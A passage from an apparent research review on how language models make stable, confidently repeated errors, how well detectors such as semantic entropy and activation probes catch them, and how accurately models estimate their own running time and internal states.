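Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much worse detectors perform on stable errors. They recorded a model's answer at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. They called the mistake a *self-consistent error* if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and an *inconsistent error* otherwise.

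Some errors in the first group may still vary a little. A model that gives a different answer one time in ten has a 21% chance of producing 15 matching samples. A temperature of 0.5 also produces less variation than the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

Tan and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on science and trivia questions. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question type. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, here to predict whether an answer is wrong.

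| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe with a second model's activations added | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy's collapse follows almost entirely from how the errors were defined. If every wrong answer has zero entropy, no right answer can score lower. In the AUROC calculation, a right answer that never varies ties with the wrong ones and counts as half a point, while one that varies counts as zero. The AUROC is half the share of right answers that never vary, so it cannot exceed 0.5. The two scores just above 0.5 presumably come from small differences between the detector's calculation and the test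 that defined the errors.

The other rows are more informative because the definition doesn't force those methods to fail. All of them do worse on self-consistent errors, but the probes still do much better than guessing. A model's activations therefore contain some information about whether an answer is wrong, even when its repeated answers contain none. This resembles the Qwen3-Omni results on synchrony, where the activations contained more timing information than the answers did.

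To add a second model, Tan and colleagues had it read the question and the first model's answer, then trained another probe on its activations. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes' scores:

score = (1 − λ) × own probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose the weight λ that worked best on separate validation data. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-parameter one raised it to 0.879. The large model's probe scored 0.874 alone, so most of that gain probably comes from the larger model's greater knowledge. The small Llama's probe scored only 0.813 alone but improved the combination, which suggests that the two models' probes also miss different errors.

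Tan and colleagues tried a second model because different models rarely make the same self-consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error. But the Llama model is five times larger and must have answered many of these questions correctly. The figure would probably be higher if it covered only questions that both models got wrong.

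### Confident errors when the model has the answer

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for stable errors that missing or false information would not explain. They selected questions that a model answered correctly every time, both at temperature 0 and when sampled, and then put each question in two new settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In the other, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

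Some of the answers became wrong. The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors were on the "certain" side of the threshold.

Any threshold will misclassify some errors, so these confident errors could be noise. If they were, those in the child's setting should have overlapped with those in the students' setting only by chance. For Llama on trivia questions, the two sets overlapped by 27% when the researchers measured certainty by token probability, compared with 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. With semantic entropy, the overlap was 17% compared with 3%. A question that produced a confident error in one setting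 was therefore more likely than chance to produce one in the other, though most such questions did so in only one setting.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, classify errors by whether the model knows the correct answer and whether it is certain of the wrong one. Models were certain of a wrong answer despite knowing the correct one at rates of 9% to 43%. To check that the model knew the answer, the researchers *steered* it, adding a vector to its activations to push it towards correct answers. Steering should help only if the model has a correct answer to recover. It reduced errors by up to 22% where the researchers had judged that the model knew the answer, and by less than 8% where they had judged that it did not.

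Both papers show that a model can confidently repeat a wrong answer when the right one is available in its parameters. They used altered prompts to provoke these errors, so the percentages do not measure how common such errors are in ordinary use.

### Common misconceptions

Stable errors also arise when the training texts repeat a falsehood. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions chosen because people often answer them wrongly. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60 on these questions for four models, while probes scored 0.80 to 0.94.

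The comparison may be unfair to semantic entropy. Cho and colleagues trained and tested the probes on prepared pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question, and the models read these answers rather than generating them. Semantic entropy is computed for the question, so both answers in a pair would get the same score. If the researchers also tested it on those pairs, it could hardly have distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

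The advantage of reading activations disappeared on ordinary questions. On three other question sets, asking Qwen2-7B whether an answer was true scored 0.93 to 0.95, and a method based on its activations scored 0.91 to 0.97. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA transferred badly, scoring 0.39 to 0.66 on the other sets, where guessing would score 0.5. Training probes on several sets together raised the scores to 0.73–0.91 for instruction-tuned models.

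Repeated misconceptions are hard to classify under any definition of grounding. Agrawal and colleagues would call the claim that people use 10% of their brains grounded, because it appears in the training data. It is not grounded in the sense used here, because the model would repeat it as long as people kept writing it, however much of their brains they actually used.

### Software packages that do not exist

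Invented software packages provide a cleaner test because the report has no fact to depend on. Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries, and models that write code sometimes recommend names that no registry contains. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with at least 21.7% of those that open models recommended.

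The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times.

| How often the invented name came back | Share of invented packages |
|---|---|
| In all ten reruns | 43% |
| In two to nine reruns | about 15% |
| In one rerun | about 3% |
| Never | 39% |

Most inventions therefore either always recur or never do. A check that trusted any name repeated ten times would have accepted 43% of them.

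The sample over-represents inventions that a model repeats often, because a name it gives one time in ten is only a tenth as likely to appear in the original run as a name it gives every time. So 43% is the chance that an invention a user encounters will be fully repeatable. The share must be smaller among all the names that a model might invent.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove these inventions, because the invented name is often the most probable one. When Spracklen and colleagues restricted sampling to the more probable tokens, the rate of invention rose by an average of 1.16%.

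Few of the invented Python package names are misspellings. Only 13% were within two characters of a real name, and nearly half differed by six or more. Only 0.17% were packages that had been deleted. But 8.7% were real JavaScript packages. With the JavaScript names, the model may have been repeating something true in the wrong context, much as GPT-4 did with Hillier and Lieberman.

Changing the question exposed many invented package names. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models a mix of real and invented names and asked about each one, "Is [package name] a valid Python package?" Three models answered correctly more than 75% of the time, including for names they had invented themselves. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid.

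Attackers may register a package name that models often invent and fill the package with malicious code. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, found that someone registered about 1% of invented names within six months. Once someone registers a name, the model's recommendation refers to a real package, although the model has not changed. Churilov therefore counted a name as invented if the package did not exist when the model produced it.

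### When different models give the same wrong answer

If one model's repeated answer is weak evidence, asking other models might help. When models can name anything, they seem to mostly invent different names. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the distinct invented names each came from only one of the 16 models, even though several of the models were closely related.

However, different models sometimes invent the same package names. Churilov ran almost 40,000 of the same prompts once on each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and 104 invented names were common to all five. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) reports that newer models tend to make one-off mistakes rather than converge on one invented package. Both findings can be true, since models that share 104 invented names can also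 make up far more one-off names.

Models agree far more often on multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found agreement well above chance. Two models that both miss a question with three wrong options would agree a third of the time by chance, but one pair of related Llama models agreed 97% of the time. Accurate models agreed on their errors more than weak ones did.

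The multiple-choice format explains some of the difference, because every model gets the same few options and one wrong option may seem more plausible than the rest. A model that invents a package has no such list, so two models are unlikely to invent the same name unless something in their training leads both to it.

Unanimous errors sometimes turn out to be correct answers. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 multiple-choice questions that all 37 models tested had apparently got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same option. In six of those seven cases, the answer key was wrong or the question had more than one correct option. Similarly, 26 of the 127 names in an earlier version of Churilov's list of shared inventions came from correct code in which a real package goes by a different name.

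Agreement between models is thus stronger evidence than one model's agreement with itself, particularly when the answer is open-ended. It is still weaker than agreement between independent witnesses, because the models learned from overlapping texts. As with ISO's reference values, a consensus does not reveal an error that all the models share.

### Detectors in 2026

Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, tested detectors that read a model's activations against ones that compare repeated answers, in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. A small classifier that read a model's activations or attention did better than semantic entropy and another method based on repeated sampling. The models gave many more wrong answers in languages such as Bengali than in English, but the detectors' accuracy usually fell much less.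 Classifiers trained only on English did poorly in the other languages, which fits the poor transfer that Cho and colleagues found between question sets. Semantic entropy has the advantage of needing no training examples.

Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two open models. The table shows how often seven uncertainty-based detectors missed errors that persist through every rewording of the question, and how often they missed errors that some rewording corrects.

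| Instructions to the model | Persistent errors missed | Correctable errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 34% | 36% |
| One instruction also allows "I don't know" | 50% | 36% |

When models are told to give only the answer, persistent errors are no harder to detect, perhaps because the wrong answer sometimes changes each time the question is asked, which repeated sampling would catch.

When models can answer "I don't know", they do so in place of most of their persistent errors, and the detectors miss, on average, half of the few errors that remain. Miss rates had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points across detectors, so the average is a poor guide to any one of them.

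Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that read internal activations were best at detecting persistent errors. Correcting the errors was harder. Only methods that supplied outside information made a clear difference, and they corrected only about 20% of the errors.

### How much a repeated answer is worth

Repeating a question measures how concentrated a model's answers are. Training may have concentrated them on the fact, a misconception, a similar book's authors or a plausible name for a package, and we can't tell which from ten identical answers.

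In the package results, an invented package name has a 43% chance of recurring in all ten reruns. The corresponding chance for a real package is unknown, but it cannot exceed 100%. Agreement across all ten reruns therefore favours a real package by a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.43, or about 2.3.

In tests by Spracklen and colleagues, an average of 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended were invented. At that rate, the odds that a given package is real are 94.8 to 5.2, or about 18 to 1. If the package appears again in all ten reruns, the odds rise to at most 42 to 1. At least 2.3% of the packages that pass this test are therefore invented, so the test removes at best slightly more than half of the risk.

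A name that never reappears is probably stronger evidence, in this case that the package is invented. Of the invented packages, 39% never reappeared. If the same were true of only 5% of real ones, a hypothetical figure, the odds that the package is real would fall from 18 to 1 to about 2.3 to 1, and the chance that it is invented would rise from 5% to 30%. The true figure for real packages could be higher, because several packages often do the same job and a model may recommend a different one each time.

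## How the mix of errors changes with model size and reasoning length

Repeating a question catches erratic inventions but misses stable ones, so the check is less useful when more of a model's errors are stable. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) measured the share of stable errors in four fairly small open models. They asked each trivia question three times and kept the questions that a model never got right. They called an error a *ghost* if at least two of the three wrong answers matched, and *flickering* if all three differed. Ghosts made up 59% to 77% of the errors in three models but only 16% to 30% in the fourth, Dream.

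The table compares Dream with another model, LLaDA, on one set of questions. The detector scores each question by how much the three answers disagree.

| | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors that are ghosts | 77% | 30% |
| AUROC on ghosts | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| AUROC on flickering errors | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| AUROC on all errors | 0.61 | 0.77 |

The last row is the average of the two rows above it, weighted by the shares of ghosts and flickering errors. The detector is worse at catching Dream's flickering errors than LLaDA's, but it does better on Dream overall because Dream has fewer ghosts.

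Two matching wrong answers out of three is a loose standard for calling an error a ghost. A model that gives one wrong answer half the time and never repeats any other would meet it 50% of the time. Far fewer than 77% of LLaDA's errors might stay the same over ten repeats.

The mix also depends on the questions. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, changed the format of multiple-choice questions, for example by reordering the options. Models were about equally accurate on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions, and Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. But after the format changes, they repeated most of their errors on TruthfulQA and only a minority of those on Med-HALT. GPT-NeoX-20B, for example, changed its answer to 23% of the TruthfulQA questions and 52% of the Med-HALT ones.

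### A measure of how variable errors are

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the mix changes as models grow and reason for longer. They split the error on each question into squared bias and variance, and defined *error-incoherence* as the share due to variance:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time. High scores are harder to interpret, as a multiple-choice example shows. Give the option that the model picks a value of 1 and the others 0. A wrong answer then differs from the correct one by 1 on two options, for a squared error of 2. If w is the share of answers that are wrong, the average error is 2w. If C is the chance that two wrong answers match, the squared bias works out as w²(1 + C). Therefore, for one question,

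error-incoherence = 1 − w(1 + C)/2

| Answers to a question with four options | w | C | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Never right, spread evenly over the wrong options | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Spread evenly over all four options | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Right nine times in ten, otherwise the same wrong option | 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 |

A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, while one that usually answers correctly, with occasional slips, scores 0.9, so high error-incoherence is not a sign of invention. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a logarithmic version of the measure but found the same overall patterns with the squared version used here.

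The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all of which write out their reasoning before answering. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. The models gave at least 30 answers per question. For GPQA and MMLU, these came from ten prompts with different sets of example questions, each sampled three times, so the scatter comes from both changing the prompt and repeating it.

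### Errors vary more when reasoning is longer

When Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length across all these tasks. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for difficulty, they split the answers to each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. The half with longer reasoning had much higher error-incoherence, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Splitting the SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave a similar result.

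The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that this may reflect the questions rather than the models. A short argument may support only one or two of the answer options, while a long one can make any of them look plausible. The split can't rule this out, because the models determined how long they reasoned.

When the researchers raised the reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. So although long reasoning accompanies variable errors, there is little evidence that it causes them.

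### Turning reasoning on makes wrong answers more alike

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, which doesn't change their parameters. Althoubi sampled eight answers per question from the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions on five question sets, then calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match (C in the formula above).

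Reasoning raised C in all ten comparisons. On GPQA, C rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model. On 500 open-ended mathematics problems, the smaller model produced 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it. Reasoning also makes models more accurate, so the errors in the two modes come from different questions. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. C was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough questions.

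This need not conflict with Hägele and colleagues' result, because reasoning changes both terms in the formula. With the two GPQA values of C, if reasoning cuts the share of wrong answers to a question from 60% to 40%, error-incoherence rises from 0.51 to 0.65, even though the remaining wrong answers are more alike. Althoubi also compares reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compare shorter with longer reasoning.

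A detector that relies on disagreement performed slightly worse with reasoning. On the mathematics problems, agreement between the smaller model's answers predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95 without reasoning and 0.92 with it.

### Larger models

Hägele and colleagues found that the trend with model size depended on question difficulty. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models had lower error-incoherence on the easiest questions and tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Bias fell with size at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions and so became a larger share of the error. Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions.

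RobertM's post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's abstract emphasises the exceptions. In Gemma 3, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups. Hägele and colleagues call the relationship inconsistent in their online summary. RobertM also notes that a model with almost no error can have high error-incoherence, and that a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as perfectly coherent. In a reply, the paper's side agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency".

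Tan and colleagues found a clearer trend on short factual questions. They counted an error as self-consistent only if the model repeated it in all 15 resamplings. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

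Stable errors can become a larger share of a model's errors even if their number stays the same. Suppose a small model makes 300 erratic errors and 100 stable ones, while a large model makes 100 of each. The stable share doubles from 25% to 50%. A check that compares repeated answers would catch a smaller fraction of the large model's errors, even though the large model makes fewer errors overall.

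The two papers agree that, on easy questions, a larger share of the remaining errors is stable in larger models. They differ only on the hardest questions, which Hägele and colleagues selected for long reasoning. Tan and colleagues' tests include no comparable questions. The trend on the hardest questions is noisy, so this difference is weak evidence of a conflict.

Size may not be the only reason for the stable errors, because Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and a lower temperature makes a model repeat its most likely answer more often. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one 80% of the time at temperature 1. The chance that it gives the wrong answer 15 times in a row is 4%. At temperature 0.5, it gives the wrong answer 94% of the time, and the chance of 15 in a row rises to 40%.

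Later training may also contribute. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that in base models, which have had only the first stage of training, the share of samples that give a particular answer matches fairly well the chance that the answer is right. This was true of both small and large models, but later training could break the match. Where the two match well, an answer that appears in every sample should almost always be right, so self-consistent errors should be rare at any model size. Tan and colleagues tested models that had been through later training.

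Althoubi's figures also give no evidence that size alone makes wrong answers more alike. Without reasoning, C was slightly lower for the 32-billion-parameter model than for the smaller one on all five question sets. With reasoning, it was lower on three and higher on two. This comparison is rough because the two models got different questions wrong.

Length and size may also interact within a single long answer. In *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026), larger models made fewer false claims at the start of an answer, but their error rate rose proportionally faster as the answer went on. Proportional increases can mislead when the starting rate is low. For example, an error rate that triples from 2% to 6% still produces fewer false claims than one that rises from 20% to 30%.

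None of these counts shows what makes an error stable. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training, but they tested neither. Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) suggests that some stable answers may also depend on where an option appears in the list. In 28% of GPQA cases, GPT-4.1 gave a confident wrong answer to every person who ran the test. When Ding shuffled the answer options, accuracy fell, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini tended to avoid option D whatever it contained.

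### Inconsistencies that survive rewording

In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) separated stable from erratic inconsistency in the probability judgements of seven newer models. The test relies on the law of total probability, under which an event's probability must equal its average probability across the possible circumstances, weighted by how likely each one is.

In one example, a model reads reports about whether a textile plant will close, along with the track records of the newspapers that made them. One newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if that newspaper is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall chance is therefore

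0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, then compared the model's direct answer for the event with the probability calculated from its other answers. The difference, measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the *residual*. Near 50%, a residual of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

To find out which inconsistencies were stable, Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings, which gave 83 sets of three residuals. Residuals of −0.3, 0 and 0.3 would suggest noise, while 0.3 under every wording would suggest a persistent inconsistency. Averaging three residuals leaves a third of the noise variance, so Potash subtracted that amount:

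persistent² = average of (mean residual)² − noise²/3

The *shared lean* in the table is the average signed residual, meaning the offset between a model's direct answers and its calculated ones.

| Model | Noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Shared lean | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | −0.01 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | +0.01 | 500 |
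| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | +0.08 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | +0.05 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | −0.11 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | −0.07 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | +0.14 | 1,100 |

GLM and Gemini are about equally noisy, but Gemini's persistent residual is more than twice as large, so averaging over several wordings should help GLM more. But the intervals overlap, so the difference between the two models is uncertain. Potash asked each wording only once, so the noise includes ordinary sampling variation.

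The persistent residuals mostly differ from question to question. An offset shared across questions accounts for only about 15% of Gemini's squared persistent residual, so subtracting a constant would correct little of the inconsistency.

Potash found that the residual was not reliably larger or smaller when one wording of a question led a model to reason for longer. This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues' result, because a residual compares answers to different questions, while error-incoherence concerns repeated answers to the same question.

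Larger residuals went with larger errors in every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since two estimates that disagree cannot both be right. But agreement between them does not show that either depends on the evidence. A model that ignored the newspapers' records and answered 50% to every question would have a residual of zero, because 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Like the studies that count right and wrong answers, this test measures how often a pattern occurs, not whether the reports are grounded.

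## Self-reports checked against a measured quantity

Researchers can often check a model's report about itself against a record, such as a clock reading, a log of its actions or a measurement of its activations. Sometimes they can also change the quantity the model is reporting on and see whether the report changes with it.

### Estimating how long a task will take

A model's estimate of its own running time is simple to check against a clock. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the models. The tasks included short programs, summaries, stories and logic puzzles.

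| Model | Median of estimate ÷ actual time | Correlation with actual time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

GPT-5's estimates were typically six times too long, but they tended to rise with the real duration, like readings from a working instrument with the wrong scale. Dividing them all by 6.11 would remove most of the bias. The corrected estimates would still be rough, because their correlation of 0.55 with the real duration means they account for only about 30% of its variation.

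With 68 tasks, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be significant, so neither small open model's estimates detectably tracked its own running time. OLMo3-7B's errors also changed with difficulty, much as they would if it gave the same default answer every time. Its estimates were typically 1.79 times the actual time for easy tasks, 0.87 times for medium, 0.69 times for hard and 0.39 times for very hard. A single fixed answer doesn't fit perfectly, though, because it would have produced the highest ratio on the trivial tasks, where the ratio was only 1.15.

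GPT-5 has a setting for how much it reasons, which changes the running time without changing the task. The median ratio of estimated to actual time fell from 7.78 at the lowest setting to 3.78 at the highest, whereas it would have stayed the same if the estimates had allowed for the change in running time. Garikaparthi argues that the ratio fell because GPT-5's running time rose toward the human-scale times it was already giving, not because its estimates improved.

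The evidence from Qwen3-8B is less clear. Switching on its reasoning made its output three to five times longer, but the median ratio fell only from 0.78 to 0.59. If running time grew as much as the output, the estimates must have at least roughly doubled, although Garikaparthi concludes that they did not account for the extra work.

### Tasks that sound hard but finish quickly

Garikaparthi also asked the models which of two tasks would take them longer. They were nearly always right on random pairs, but one task often took two to four times as long as the other, and a rule such as "code takes longer than summaries" was usually enough to pick the slower one. A harder test used 11 pairs in which the task that sounded more difficult finished first. For example, writing the coding exercise FizzBuzz took 4.7 seconds, while the simpler task of swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds.

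GPT-5 chose correctly on only two of the 11 pairs, while the other models got five or six right. This suggests that GPT-5 used difficulty, which usually correlates with duration, as a shortcut.

Eleven pairs is a very small sample. Random guessing would get two or fewer right 3.3% of the time, and with four models tested, the chance that at least one would score that low by luck is about 12%. In four of the pairs, the two durations differed by less than a second. The paper also lists only one set of durations, although the four models run at different speeds.

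Even if the result holds, GPT-5's estimates have some basis. Difficulty is one of the causes of duration, and a forecast can only use causes that are already present. The estimates seem to lack information about GPT-5 itself, such as how fast it runs.

### Forecasts by newer agents

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, tested newer models working as agents, which can use tools and run programs. They asked each agent to forecast how long it would take on 222 tasks, from multiple-choice questions to research projects, and then measured its actual time in a separate run with no time limit.

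They fitted a line to the logarithms of the times. On this scale, forecasts that are always three times too long have a constant offset, and a slope of 1 means forecasts double when running times double. In the table, the average ratio shows the bias, and the typical miss is the average factor by which forecasts are wrong in either direction.

| Agent | Median running time | Median forecast | Slope | Average ratio of forecast to actual | Typical miss |
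|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 13 min | 15 min | 0.89 | 1.3 | 2.6 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 min | 15 min | 1.12 | 1.4 | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 min | 15 min | 0.89 | about 3 | 3.8 times |

All three slopes are close to 1, so none of the agents gave a default answer. Sol's offset is the largest but also the easiest to correct. If Sol's errors are roughly normal on the logarithmic scale, dividing its forecasts by 3 would reduce its typical miss from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6, the same as Fable's.

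But all three agents had the same median forecast, so their offsets differ largely because some run longer than others. The forecasts may mostly reflect general knowledge about the tasks. Anyone who reads the descriptions can see that a multiple-choice question will take less time than a research project, and forecasts based only on that knowledge would produce a positive slope.

An earlier post by the same team, *your agents are not time aware*, includes an experiment on a narrower range of tasks, in which the agents had to rebuild programs from compiled copies. Opus 4.8 forecast 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. Both slopes were low, at 0.24 and 0.19, so each agent was giving nearly the same forecast every time, around an hour and a half. Opus 4.8 looked accurate because its runs happened to last about that long.

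When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked instead how long a skilled human professional would need, Fable 5's estimates became about four times longer and Sol's about three times longer, so the original forecasts aren't simply estimates of human time.

The direction of the bias also depends on what the agent forecasts. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that coding agents systematically underestimated how many tokens they would use, though their predictions correlated modestly with actual use. We therefore can't assume that an offset measured in minutes applies to tokens. Similarly, people's offsets for sight and sound didn't carry over to sight and touch.

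### Recalling how long a task took

A forecast of how long a task will take has to be partly a guess, but an estimate made afterward is about something that has already happened. Garikaparthi showed each model its own response, without any timing information, and asked how long it had taken. OLMo3-7B's estimates averaged about 30 seconds for tasks that took 27 seconds, with a median ratio of 0.94.

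Garikaparthi treats this near-match as a coincidence and cites a correlation of −0.06, but that figure is for the advance estimates, and the paper reports no separate correlation for recall. The average can't show whether the match is a coincidence, because a model that always answered "30 seconds" would come about as close.

GPT-4o's answers are easier to interpret because some of its running times were very different. Garikaparthi gave it six jobs that required tools. The recalled times below are calculated from the paper's rounded ratios.

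| Job | Actual time | Recalled time |
|---|---|---|
| Build a web page | 8 s | about 10 s |
| Debug a project | 12 s | about 30 s |
| Analyse data | 616 s | about 30 s |
| Build a command-line tool | 615 s | about 30 s |
| Tidy old code | 609 s | about 6 s |
| Write tests | 611 s | about 12 s |

The four long jobs took at least 50 times as long as the two short ones, but GPT-4o's time estimates were no higher. On ordinary single-response tasks, it had recalled taking 42 seconds when it took 8. Its estimates went from five times too long to at least twenty times too short, so the error is not a constant offset. All four long runs lasted just over ten minutes, which suggests a time limit. If the model spent most of that time waiting for a stalled tool, the transcript may have contained little sign of the delay.

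Newer agents report durations very accurately when they have evidence to consult. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how long their own finished runs of 23 tasks had taken. With an ordinary transcript, Sol's estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues, Sol's typical error rose to a factor of 5.38, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6.

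The agents mostly read the time from their transcripts. Those reports are grounded, because a different running time would have left different timestamps, but they depend on a written record, as Gemini's judgment of its own temperature does.

Removing the cues also removed the models' hidden reasoning, which makes the test harder than it sounds. Most of the work on multiple-choice questions is reasoning, and these questions accounted for most of Sol's and Astra's errors. On the other tasks, estimates were typically off by a factor of only 1.4 to 2.0, so the models could still get some indication of the time from the rest of the transcript.

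Without time cues, Astra gave no number in 29 of its 46 replies until the researchers asked again for a best estimate. Sol gave a number every time and had the largest errors. Averaging all the answers hides this difference between admitting ignorance and giving a number anyway.

Without timestamps, models can still use the amount of text to judge how long a response took. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed six models pairs of responses and asked which had taken longer to generate. When told that the speed was constant, the models were right 67% to 92% of the time, mostly by comparing lengths. They then added token counts and timestamps showing that the longer response had taken less time. The two smallest models followed the timestamps in only 13% to 16% of cases and two larger ones in less than half, while two reasoning models did so at least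 94% of the time. Length is a useful cue when speed is constant, but some models rely on it even when a better cue is available.

Agents can also copy a duration from each other. The earlier post examined AI Village, a project in which several agents work together. After an agent had seen another's estimate, its own was typically within 2 minutes of it, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. Two agents that agree on how long they worked may therefore not have estimated it independently.

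### Rating a state that no clock can measure

People also ask models to rate their own states, such as how happy they are, but there is no simple record to check these ratings against. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, used probes in place of such a record. They instructed a model to act happy and then sad, and took the difference between its average activations in the two cases as a direction. A response's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. They made similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity.

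The researchers tested eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, the researchers asked the model to rate each state from 0 to 9, then removed the question so it could not affect later turns. They compared each rating with the probe's score during the preceding response and with its score at the start of the model's answer.

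| | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, significant associations, out of 32 model–state pairs | 13 | 19 |
| Rating variance explained by the probe in those pairs | 2.0% | 13.6% |

Both percentages overstate how well the ratings generally match the probes, because they leave out every pair without a positive, significant association. The two are also averages over different sets of pairs.

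Asking the question changes what the probe measures. The probe's score at the start of the answer differed from its score at the start of an ordinary next response by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous response shifted the score just as much.

The question shifts the scores and also changes their order. If it moved every score by the same amount, the ratings could still show when the model had been happier. The scores at the start of two consecutive ordinary responses had a median correlation of 0.50, but the correlation between scores at the start of an ordinary next response and at the start of a rating was only 0.12.

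On average, ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose over the ten turns of a conversation, while the probe scores for the same states fell.

### How a grounded rating can be a poor measure

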